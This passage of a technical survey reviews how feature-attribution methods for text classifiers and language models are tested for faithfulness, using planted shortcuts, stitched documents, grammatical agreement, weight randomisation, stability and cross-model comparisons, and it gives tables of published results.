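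| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zeros as reference | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding as reference | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask symbol (BERT) or unknown-word symbol (LSTM) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, unknown-word symbol | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

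Random scores never exceeded a precision of 0.10. For BERT, the L2 and L1 norms of the gradient are clearly the best choices. Over three datasets and three shortcuts, the L2 norm's lowest precision was 0.87, for the token in context on IMDb. On the LSTM, the L2 norm usually found only one token of a two-token shortcut. Gradient times input had perfect precision for single tokens on the LSTM but did poorly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, make its gradients less noisy.

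Mean rank can distinguish methods with similar precision. For the ordered pair on a dataset of toxic comments, the LSTM's gradient had a precision of 0.56 with the L2 norm and 0.60 with the mean. The mean ranks were 13 and 21, respectively, so the mean placed the missed token much further down the ranking.

The very poor results for the mean on BERT probably have a mathematical cause. BERT normalises each token's embedding before the first layer, which includes subtracting the average of its numbers. Adding the same constant to every number in the embedding $e$ therefore changes nothing, and

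$$\sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_j} = 0.$$

The mean of the gradient is then zero apart from rounding error, and its sign is arbitrary. A token with large gradients would land near the top or the bottom of the ranking by chance. The lower-ranked of two such tokens should have about 1.5 times the mean rank of a single one. On IMDb, the mean rank was 132 for the single token and 203 and 206 for the two-token shortcuts. The L1 and L2 norms avoid this problem because positive and negative components don't cancel in them.

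On BERT, the precision of Integrated Gradients depended heavily on the reference input. With the single token on IMDb, precision was 0.99 with the mask symbol, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding. Explaining the probability instead of the logit usually lowered precision. With the mask symbol and a single token, it fell from 0.71 to 0.48 on SST-2 and from 0.69 to 0.27 on the toxic comments. The same switch hardly affected the plain gradient, since in a two-class model it only multiplies every token's gradient by the same positive number. Using 1,000 integration steps instead of 100 rarely helped Integrated Gradients.

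LIME did worse with too few samples, especially on long texts. For the ordered pair on IMDb with BERT, its precision was 0.44 with 100 altered copies of the text, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000. The unknown-word symbol usually worked better than the mask symbol, perhaps because only the unknown-word symbol appears in fine-tuning.

All these figures come from one training run per model. They also show how easily a researcher can blame a method for poor results caused by a bad setting. In concurrent work, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single-token shortcuts on SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time, and Bastings and colleagues point out that Pezeshkpour's group had used the mean.

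### Making the other words useless

A model need not use a planted feature, even one that always matches the label, because the original evidence may be enough. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in a benchmark of dog and bird photographs. Each animal had its own type of background, and the benchmark treated the background as the correct explanation. But a model trained on the photographs could classify them by the animal alone.

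An experimenter can make a planted feature necessary for high accuracy by reassigning the labels. In a two-class task, the experimenter keeps each label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise, then plants a feature that matches the new label. A model that ignores the planted feature can't have an expected accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$, the original evidence doesn't help predict the new label, so a model with 97% accuracy must be using the planted feature.

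The planted feature should also appear in both classes. If only positive texts contain a marker, a model may label a text negative because the marker is missing, and no word in the text corresponds to that reason. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") in 12,000 beer reviews, using "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in the others.

A BiLSTM with one attention layer, much like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, reached over 97% accuracy. It put 8.6% of its attention on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. Zhou and colleagues then made the articles informative in only one half of each review and replaced those in the other half with "a" or "the" at random. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the share of attention over 11 training runs, with the share of words in parentheses.

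| Informative articles | Attention on informative articles | Attention on uninformative articles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3% ± 2.4 (7.9%) | none present |
| First half only | 15.9% ± 25.7 (4.1%) | 5.9% ± 4.0 (3.8%) |
| Second half only | 12.0% ± 8.4 (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) |

With a standard deviation of 25.7, a single run can be misleading. The first model that Zhou and colleagues trained with informative articles in the first half put its attention almost exclusively on them. The pattern did not persist in the other runs, so testing only that model would have led to the wrong conclusion that attention passes the test.

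This result is strong evidence against reading an attention heat map as a list of the words a BiLSTM used. It is weaker evidence about the attention layer itself, because the BiLSTM's hidden state at "beer" can encode that "the" came just before it.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. Most of these models selected the articles almost perfectly when all of them were informative. When only the articles in one half were informative, a version trained by reinforcement learning missed some of them and selected uninformative ones instead. This fault would not have shown up in a test where every article was informative.

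### Documents stitched together

Planting a token requires training a new model. An experimenter can instead build inputs for an existing model by joining sentences from texts with different labels. If the model classifies the combined text as positive, the evidence should come from the sentences taken from positive texts.

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) builds each test document from ten random sentences, taken either from Yelp reviews or from newsgroup posts on 20 topics. An attribution method scores a hit if the word it ranks highest comes from a text whose label matches the model's prediction for the whole document. The paper also uses a grammatical test, in which a model reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. The highest-ranked word should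 be the verb's subject.

The table gives the share of hits for their LSTMs and includes two methods not described above. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output backward through the layers much as DeepLIFT does, but without a reference input. LIMSSE, their own method, is a variant of LIME that runs the model on short passages of one to six words.

| Method | Stitched Yelp reviews | Stitched newsgroup posts | Subject of the verb |
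|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Last word before the verb | | | 0.66 |

On Yelp, a random word scores 0.70, presumably because a document that the model classifies as positive usually contains more positive sentences than negative ones. The newsgroup results are therefore more informative. LIMSSE does best there, but in the grammatical test it is barely better than always choosing the last word. A six-word passage often can't include both a distant subject and the words next to the verb, so LIMSSE tends to highlight any noun with the right grammatical number.

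The L2 norm found shortcuts well in BERT but performs at about chance level on stitched documents. The two tests used different models, but they also set different tasks. A norm is never negative, so it can't separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. A text with a planted shortcut may contain little evidence against the label, while a stitched document contains many sentences that oppose it.

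*TextFocus*, by Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), applies the idea to DistilBERT and uses all the scores instead of only the top word. Half of the sentences belong to the class to explain, and the model classifies each sentence correctly on its own. Let $P$ be the total size of the positive scores and $N$ that of the negative scores, with each sentence's scores divided by its length. The measure is the share of attribution with the right sign:

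$$\frac{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{other}}}{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{target}} + P_{\text{other}} + N_{\text{other}}}.$$

If the target-class sentences have 0.4 of positive and 0.1 of negative attribution, and the other sentences have 0.2 and 0.3, the score is (0.4 + 0.3)/1.0 = 0.7. A method that assigns signs at random scores about 0.5.

Integrated Gradients scored 0.918 on SST-2, 0.830 on IMDb and 0.943 on tweets labelled with six emotions. LIME scored 0.902, 0.852 and 0.845 on the same datasets. DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP, gradient times input and the plain gradient all stayed near 0.5. This was to be expected for the plain gradient, because Mariotti and colleagues averaged over each embedding, and DistilBERT normalises its embeddings as BERT does.

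The result for DeepLIFT is more useful. Neely and colleagues had found that DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients gave almost uncorrelated token rankings on DistilBERT, but the correlation could not show which method was at fault. *TextFocus* suggests that DeepLIFT was, at least in the settings it tested.

Stitched documents avoid the broken sentences that removal tests create, but a classifier trained on single sentences has rarely processed four at once. Mariotti and colleagues partly tested whether this matters by repeating one sentence several times in a row. The ranking of its tokens stayed much the same in each position, with a rank-biased overlap of about 0.9. A larger problem is that the ground-truth labels apply to whole sentences. A positive review may include a complaint, and a method that correctly marks the complaint as negative loses points for it.

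### The noun that governs the verb

Grammar can identify more precisely which words should matter to a language model's prediction. In "the consultant that loves the parents", the next verb should be singular because of "consultant", even though "parents" is closer. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) pass an attribution if it scores at least one noun that matches the predicted verb's number above every noun that doesn't. When the model predicts the wrong number, a noun with that wrong number should score highest. They test pronouns in the same way, using nouns for men and women.

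A model's next-word prediction depends on more than grammar. After "At the polling station people", a model may predict "vote" partly because of "polling station". Ding and Koehn therefore replaced the model's last layer with a small classifier that predicts only singular or plural (or the gender of the pronoun), and applied the attribution methods to that prediction.

The table shows the share of texts on which each method passed. All three methods multiply by the input, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 30 noisy copies of the text.

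| Texts | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, SmoothGrad | LSTM, Integrated Gradients | Transformer, gradient | Transformer, SmoothGrad | Transformer, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs, newspaper sentences | 0.452 | 0.780 | 0.816 | 0.551 | 0.842 | 0.734 |
| Verbs, constructed sentences | 0.304 | 0.950 | 0.888 | 0.723 | 0.895 | 0.849 |
| Pronouns, long documents | 0.288 | 0.799 | 0.585 | 0.674 | 0.956 | 0.829 |
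| Pronouns, constructed sentences | 0.403 | 0.984 | 0.881 | 0.781 | 0.994 | 0.806 |

Gradient times input does worse on the LSTM than guessing, which would pass about half the time. SmoothGrad is the best method for the Transformer on all four sets. Ding and Koehn warn against generalising these results, even to smaller versions of the same model, because changing the depth or width altered them without a clear pattern.

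Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, apply the test to newer generators, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3, as well as BERT. They use real sentences with the subject marked and need no extra classifier. They explain the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, such as "are" and "is". If "are" has a logit of 9.0 and "is" has 7.5, they explain the difference of 1.5. A word that raises both logits by the same amount does not affect this difference. One of their scores is the share of positive attribution that falls on the subject.

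Arras and colleagues leave out Integrated Gradients because its results can depend strongly on the reference input and other settings, which a user has no way to choose without knowing the correct attributions. A planted shortcut could provide known attributions for choosing these settings, but the settings that work best for an artificial token may not work best for grammar.

### Rank correlation with a known answer

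When attribution methods disagree, a known answer can also help show which of them, if either, is right. Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, give an example without a known answer, a classifier that identifies poisonous mushrooms. SHAP and LIME chose different top features for 1,527 of 3,916 poisonous specimens, and nothing in the dataset shows which method was right.

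They therefore generated strings of symbols from formal grammars. In their simplest example, a grammar builds eight-digit strings from two-digit blocks, and a string is positive if any block occurs more than twice. The string 11000000 is positive because the block 00 occurs three times, so its last six digits are the correct explanation. The informative positions vary from string to string, so a classifier cannot rely on a fixed position.

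Yalcin and colleagues measured the share of the correct symbols that each method placed in its top $k$. With random forests (collections of decision trees) as the classifiers, SHAP scored 26% higher than LIME on average in one experiment and 37% higher in another. Both methods did worse on more complex grammars, but so did the classifiers, so some of the apparent errors may be accurate descriptions of a poor classifier. Yalcin and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring only correct predictions. However, a forest can label a string correctly without having learned the block rule, and they did not perform the kind of verification that Bastings and colleagues did.

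When the true importance of each word is known, a method could also be scored by rank correlation, which Neely and colleagues accept when one of the orderings is the true one. Suppose a model adds the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for four words, and a method ranks them correctly except for swapping the middle two. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The calculation is the same as for comparing two attribution methods, but here the discordant pair must be the method's mistake.

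Most planted evidence reveals only part of the true ordering. With a two-token shortcut in a text of 20 tokens, each shortcut token should outrank the other 18, which gives the order of 36 of the 190 pairs. The order of the other 18 tokens is unknown, so a fair correlation has to leave out the pairs among them. If a method ranks the shortcut tokens first and eleventh, 27 of the 36 known pairs are concordant and nine are discordant, so tau is 0.5. Inventing an order for the other tokens and correlating the method's full ranking with it would bring back the noise that made tau hard to interpret.

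### From artificial tokens to ordinary evidence

A method that finds an artificial token may still miss the evidence in an ordinary review, where dozens of words may each contribute a little. In the results of Bastings and colleagues, success carried over poorly even from one decisive token to two. Gradient times input found the single token on the LSTM every time, but on IMDb its precision fell to 0.35 for the token in context. A whole review of mild praise differs from the single-token case much more than the two-token case does.

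An experimenter can move gradually towards natural evidence by raising $r$ in the procedure of Zhou and colleagues, but the correct attribution is then known less exactly. They calculate that, for a nearly perfect classifier, Shapley values should give the planted feature at least a share of $1.5 - r$ of the total attribution. That share is 100% at $r = 0.5$ and anywhere from 70% to 100% at $r = 0.8$, because the original evidence now predicts the label 80% of the time and the model may or may not use it. In their image experiments, many attributions fell outside even this wider range.

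The answer keys from grammar and stitched documents have a different weakness. They identify the words that should matter, but a model may use others. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good clue that the verb is plural, but Poerner and colleagues don't count it as correct because it isn't a noun. They also found that the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A classifier probably learns to associate the name with that topic, although a person marking relevant words would skip it.

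Ding and Koehn give the example of a sentence containing "the fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". A small Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods gave the highest score to "recovery" instead of the subject, "fact". Either all three methods were wrong, or the model used the wrong noun and happened to be right. This passes Ding and Koehn's test because "recovery" is singular, but it would fail the stricter test of Poerner and colleagues. Neither result shows what the model did, so Ding and Koehn call their test one of plausibility.

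Planted shortcuts with verification avoid this uncertainty, but only for a model that the experimenter trained for the purpose. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a dry run on such a model before explaining the real one. The dry run is most useful if it uses the same architecture, similar texts and the kind of shortcut the developer fears. Because attention varied so much across their 11 runs, it should also include more than one training run.

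## Changing the model and seeing whether the explanation follows

Planting evidence requires training a model for the purpose, but another group of tests can start from any trained model. These tests keep the text fixed and change the model. A faithful attribution should change if the model now does something different with the text, and stay the same otherwise.

### Replacing trained weights with random ones

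The best-known test of the first expectation comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They designed it for image classifiers.

1. Compute an attribution for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random values, and compute the attribution again for the same image.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random. For the largest network this took 17 stages.
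4. At each stage, measure how similar the new attribution is to the original.

A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. In a related test, the experimenter shuffles the training labels and trains a second network until it memorises them. An attribution that is the same for both networks can't explain the relation between images and their correct labels.

The plain gradient changed, as it should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as the gradient passes backward, hardly changed even when every layer was randomized. Its pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model.

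Adebayo and colleagues compared feature rankings before and after randomising a model's weights. For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the rankings stayed similar when they ignored the signs of the scores, but the correlation fell to about zero when they kept the signs. A model with two inputs, $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, shows how this can happen. Let the inputs be 10 and 1, the trained weights 2 and −1, and the random weights −0.5 and 1.5. Gradient times input gives 20 and −1 before randomisation and −5 and 1.5 after it. The first input has the larger absolute score both times because it is the larger input, but both signs have reversed.

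Passing this test shows only that an attribution depends on the weights, which is necessary for faithfulness but far from sufficient.

### From pixels to tokens

The procedure needs no adaptation for text, but results from images don't necessarily hold there. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, randomised a BERT classifier for SST-2 layer by layer. They used Integrated Gradients with and without its multiplier, the difference between the input and the reference. On images, the multiplier makes the picture's outline appear in the attribution, so the explanation still looks familiar after randomisation. On text, the median similarity to the original explanation was near zero for both versions.

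Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that attributions for text are more sensitive to randomisation than attributions for images, and they give two reasons. The numbers in an embedding have no visible structure like the edges in a photograph, and summing attributions across the embedding to get one score per token lets positive and negative values cancel. Part of the difference comes from how they measured similarity, though, because they used a measure of visual structure for images and cosine similarity for text. With Spearman's rank correlation, the median was close to zero for both.

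### Two trained models and an untrained one

A text classifier usually consists of a pretrained encoder, such as BERT, and a small classification head that turns the encoder's output into a label. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) used this structure for two tests on four BERT-type encoders and four datasets.

- **Different initialisations.** They trained two classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the head. The two gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of texts, so Zafar and colleagues expected similar attributions.
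- **Untrained model.** They took the first classifier and replaced its trained head with a random one, keeping the encoder. Here they expected the attributions to differ.

They used the Jaccard index to compare the top quarter of the tokens. Two random quarters of the tokens would score about 0.14. The table gives averages over the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
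|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Gradient attributions from a trained classifier were as similar to those from an untrained classifier as to those from a second classifier trained the same way. Only KernelSHAP clearly separated the two cases, and it did so in 15 of the 16 combinations.

The set-up explains much of this. The gradient-based methods scored each token by an L2 norm. Let $J_i$ describe how the encoder's output responds to small changes in token $i$, and let $u$ be the gradient of the label's score with respect to that output. The token's gradient score is then

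$$\|J_i^\top u\|_2.$$

Replacing the head changes $u$ but not $J_i$. If the encoder barely responds to a token, the score is small for any head, and if it responds strongly, the score is large for most heads. The trained and untrained classifiers had exactly the same encoder, but the two trained ones could differ in the encoder's last two layers, which training sometimes adjusted too. So the test shows that the gradient norm reveals little about what the head has learned. The norm is still useful, since it found planted shortcuts in BERT almost every time.

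Zafar and colleagues also replaced tokens with an unknown-word symbol, highest score first, until the label changed. On SST-2, the untrained BERT classifier changed its label after 26% of the tokens were replaced in KernelSHAP's order, compared with 49% in random order. They count this as a failure because they expected no method to beat random scores on an untrained model. That expectation seems mistaken, because a random head still computes its output from the text, and a faithful attribution should find the tokens that affect that output. The result is better read as a warning that a good removal score doesn't show that a model has learned anything sensible.

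Later work repeated both tests. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, a 2023 paper that uses explanations to guide training, reports overlaps of 0.12 to 0.28 with an untrained model, but half of its overlaps between trained models were below 0.5. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences instead of tokens. For BERT on IMDb with SHAP, the top-scoring quarter of sentences was identical for two trained models in 53% of reviews. That quarter is only a few sentences, so identical sets are easier to get than with tokens.

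### Equal predictions, different reasoning

The initialisation test relies on implementation invariance, which Sarpong and Commey define as the principle that functionally equivalent models should receive identical attributions. Equivalent models give the same output for every possible input, which is a much stronger condition than predicting the same label for 98% of a test set.

Suppose model A gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive if it contains "superb" and 0.30 otherwise, and model B does the same with "moving". Both give 0.90 to "The acting is superb and moving", and if the two words always occur together in the test data, the models' predictions are identical on every test text. But when words are left out of this sentence one at a time, the probability drops by 0.60 only for "superb" in model A and only for "moving" in model B, so their leave-one-out scores differ.

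| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the full sentence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Score of "superb" | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Score of "moving" | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Both attributions are exactly right. The initialisation test would record a complete failure, although the explanations have correctly reported that the models differ.

One of Zafar and colleagues' examples may be of this kind. Two classifiers both labelled as positive a sentence that calls a film "a deftly wrought suspense yarn". The top six tokens for one included "substance", "rather" and "coloring", and for the other "heart", "suspense" and pieces of "deftly". The lists shared only "at" and "yarn". The second list looks more plausible, but the first classifier may really have relied on odd words.

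Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, found that 40% to 60% of the most important tokens changed with the seed. Gradients and LIME varied in much the same way as attention. They ask whether an explanation should describe one trained model or a whole class of models. A faithful explanation has to describe the one model that produced the output. Their remedy is consistent with this, because it averages weights during training to make the models more alike and doesn't change the attribution methods.

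Even when every attribution is faithful, explanations that change when a model is retrained are still a practical concern. Zafar and colleagues mention decisions such as whether to invest in a financial product. A customer who gets a different reason from each retrained version has good grounds for doubting the model.

### Why more change is not always better

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue against ranking attribution methods by how much their attributions change when the model's weights are randomised. They found that Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation scored worse than gradient methods on this randomisation test, but clearly better on a test that involved covering the highest-scored parts of an image and measuring the effect on the output.

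Researchers have found flaws in both the similarity measure and the randomisation itself. If a method returns fresh random numbers every time, its outputs will barely resemble each other, so pure noise gets close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so they score better than they should.

The second flaw is that a partly randomised network keeps some of its old behaviour. If the lower layers ignore a feature, the layers above them can't respond to it. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. An activation of 1 makes a larger contribution than an activation of 10 only about 6% of the time when their weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Residual connections, which bypass a layer, preserve even more of the old behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of an image network with such connections, its scores for the 1,000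 classes remained strongly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful explanation should change little.

Their experiments used only images, but the criticism also applies to text, because Transformers have the same kind of connection around every layer and Zafar and colleagues' untrained classifier kept its entire encoder. The criticism is a weaker defence of a method whose explanations stay the same when every layer is random. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check for whether randomisation has any effect, and reject it only for ranking the methods that pass.

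Hedström, Weber and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the criticism, tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Their Smooth version uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Their Efficient version drops the similarity measure and records how much more complex the explanation becomes after the whole network is randomized.

One way to measure complexity is entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is token $i$'s share of the total score. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 before randomisation and 0.25 each afterwards, entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.39. A method that always returns noise shows no such rise, so it no longer gets the best score. The repair assumes that explanations of a trained model are simpler than explanations of a random one. It could therefore underrate a faithful explanation of a classifier that uses many words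 in a long review.

Another way to fix the test is to control what the models learn. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images that contain two objects and trains one model to recognise each. The attribution should move from one object to the other when the model changes. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version, so Guided Backpropagation's earlier failure depended partly on the task. This tests the first expectation more fairly because the experimenter knows how the models' reasoning differs. For text, Zhou and colleagues' beer reviews, with informative articles in only one half, could be used to train such a pair of models.

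### Small changes to the text

The second expectation can also be tested on a single model by changing the text so slightly that the model should treat it the same way. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) call this property stability in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*. They replace a few words with synonyms, keeping the model's score for the label within a set tolerance, and search for the replacements that change the attribution's ranking most. They measure stability as Spearman's correlation between the old and new rankings.

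Their other measure, sensitivity, is closer to a removal test. It leaves the important tokens in place and shifts their embeddings. If $r$ is the set of top-scored tokens and $y$ the original label, the measure is the size of the smallest shift that changes the label,

$$\epsilon_r = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(e(x) + \delta) \neq y,$$

where $e(x)$ holds the embeddings and $\delta$ is zero outside $r$. A good attribution finds tokens for which a small shift is enough. Because the exact minimum is too hard to compute, Yin and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for attacking a model in small steps. They also average over several sizes of $r$.

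The table shows results for BERT. VaPGD, their own method, scores a token by how far its embedding moves during a similar search.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, SST-2 (higher is better) | Sensitivity, SST-2 (lower is better) | Stability, SST-2 (higher is better) | Stability, Yelp (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.458 | 0.002 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.604 | 0.662 |
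| Integrated Gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.729 | 0.793 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.850 | 0.798 |
| Gradient times input | 0.257 | 0.814 | 0.336 | 0.559 |
| Random | 0.202 | 0.853 | −0.343 | −0.254 |

LIME is best on comprehensiveness but among the worst on stability. Its random sampling may partly explain the poor stability, since even two runs on the same Yelp review could give different rankings. VaPGD leads on sensitivity partly because the method resembles the sensitivity test, just as methods that remove words have an advantage on removal tests. The plain gradient norm does almost as well on sensitivity without that advantage.

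Sensitivity and comprehensiveness also use different criteria for importance. Yin and colleagues give an example of a text that the model labels positive although it contains "hate". Deleting "hate" hardly lowers the model's confidence, but shifting its embedding might make the word negative enough to flip the label. An attribution that highlights "hate" therefore does better on sensitivity.

Low stability, like disagreement between two trained models, can come from the model or from the attribution method. Substituting a synonym can leave the score unchanged while changing the evidence the model uses, and a faithful ranking should then change too. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that telling the two causes apart requires further analysis.

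High stability proves little by itself. A method that ranks tokens in the order they appear would get a perfect stability score of 1, as long as each synonym is a single token. It would fail the randomisation test, though, and random attributions, which do best on that test, would fail the stability test. Using both tests rules out these two trivial methods, but neither test shows that a method has found the right words.

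### Agreement between different language models

Many widely used language models are closed, so outsiders often study an open model and hope that the explanation carries over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how often it does across eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, using BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. For each model they recorded the log-odds of the two answers and the leave-one-out attributions, which are the changes in log-odds after deleting one sentence or one word. The table gives the median squared correlation ($r^2$) between pairs of models.

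| What they compared | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions, all pairs | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Leave-one-out attributions, all pairs | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Attention averaged over heads and layers, open pairs | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Attention rollout, open pairs | 0.861 | 0.816 |

Attention weights are available only for open models, but the contrast remains when the comparison is limited to those models. Their sentence-level attributions had a median of only 0.399.

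Chlenski and colleagues summarise the result as models agreeing on the answer and disagreeing on the reason, but their further analysis weakens that summary. Much of the agreement in predictions comes from the difference between questions whose answer is yes and those whose answer is no. On questions with the same answer that both models got right, median agreement was about 0.2 for predictions and above 0.5 for sentence-level attributions.

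The low figure for words also doesn't prove that leave-one-out is unfaithful. Its scores are the measured effects of deleting each word, so the models did respond differently to the deletions, though some of those responses may be reactions to broken sentences. An explanation borrowed from another model can still be useful when the evidence is concentrated in one place. Where Qwen 2.5-14B relied strongly on a single sentence, that sentence was also the most influential for GPT-4o in 82% of cases, compared with 63% for a sentence chosen by word overlap with the question.

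For attention, by contrast, the models agreed closely, but one model's average attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's leave-one-out scores. Average attention and rollout were also nearly unrelated to each other, with an $r^2$ of at most 0.054. Agreement between models is therefore not enough to establish faithfulness, because both methods would pass that test while highlighting different words. As with agreement between methods, models can agree because they share a pattern that has little to do with the answer, such as attending to certain positions.

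## A set of five diagnostic properties for text classifiers

Most of the tests so far check one quality of an attribution at a time. Atanasova and colleagues assembled five tests, which they call diagnostic properties, and Neely and colleagues recommended the set in 2021 in place of rank correlation. It includes a comparison with human annotations and a removal test. The other three relate an explanation to the model's confidence or to its activations, the numbers its internal units produce while it processes a text.

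Atanasova and colleagues tested BERT, an LSTM and a CNN (a convolutional network, which classifies a text from short windows of neighbouring words). For each architecture and dataset, they trained five models from different random seeds and kept five untrained models for comparison. In all three datasets, people had marked the words that justify each text's label.

| Dataset | Mean length in tokens | Mean tokens marked | F1 of BERT, CNN, LSTM |
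|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 27.4 | 5.3 | 0.89, 0.77, 0.79 |
| Movie Reviews | 834.9 | 56.2 | 0.86, 0.77, 0.57 |
| Tweets (sentiment) | 20.5 | 10.0 | 0.78, 0.73, 0.73 |

The attribution methods came from three families. The gradient family included the plain gradient, gradient times input and Guided Backpropagation, each used with both the L2 norm and the mean. The perturbation family included leave-one-out, which replaced the omitted input with zeros, and Shapley sampling, which estimates Shapley values from a limited number of random perturbations. LIME represented the third family, methods that fit a simpler model.

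The methods tested did not include attention, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT. LIME is the only one that also appears in the comparison by Neely and colleagues. Their recommendation therefore gave researchers a way to test attention but no test results for it.

### Agreement with human rationales

This property takes the attribution scores for a text's correct label and the set of words that people marked. It measures how near the top of the ranking the marked words are, using average precision:

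$$AP = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k.$$

Here $P_k$ is the share of the top $k$ tokens that people marked, and $R_k$ is the share of all marked tokens that are in the top $k$. Suppose people marked "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive", and a method ranks the words in the order "gorgeous", "movie", "witty", "seductive", "a". The marked words are at ranks 1, 3 and 4, where precision is 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the average precision is 0.81. The mean average precision is the mean of this value over all texts, and higher is better.

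A good score shows that an explanation is plausible, but not necessarily faithful, as Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge. They include the property because explanations that resemble human ones should be easier for users to understand. The explanations are for the correct label even when the model predicted another one, so when the model is wrong, they don't explain the output a user would see.

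The numbers are hard to interpret without the random baseline, which depends on how many words people marked. Random scores reach 0.573 on the tweets, where people marked about half of the tokens, but only 0.079 on Movie Reviews. The best result for BERT on Movie Reviews, 0.193, looks poor but is therefore well above chance.

Even an agreement score above chance may depend little on what a model has learned. On e-SNLI, the L2 norm of the gradient scored 0.502 for trained LSTMs and 0.410 for untrained ones, compared with 0.297 for random attributions. On Movie Reviews, training the LSTM raised agreement only from 0.106 to 0.108.

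### Confidence indication

When a model recognises a strong pattern, the words in the pattern should have high scores for the predicted class and low scores for the others. If so, an explanation should reveal how confident the model was. For two classes, the test sums the differences between each token's scores,

$$SD = \sum_j \left(\phi_j^{\text{predicted}} - \phi_j^{\text{other}}\right).$$

With more classes, the largest, smallest and average differences replace the single difference. A logistic regression then predicts the model's confidence from these values. The test's score is the regression's mean absolute error, and lower is better. If the regression predicts 0.90 and the model's confidence was 0.98, the error for that text is 0.08.

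BERT is nearly always confident, so a regression could get a small error by always predicting the average confidence. Atanasova and colleagues therefore also trained the regression on data that repeated the lower-confidence examples until each tenth of the confidence scale had the same number of examples.

Shapley sampling does well on this test partly for an arithmetical reason. Shapley values satisfy completeness, so the scores for the predicted class add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In a two-class model the scores for the other class add up to the negative of that, which gives

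$$SD = 2\left(f(x) - f(x')\right).$$

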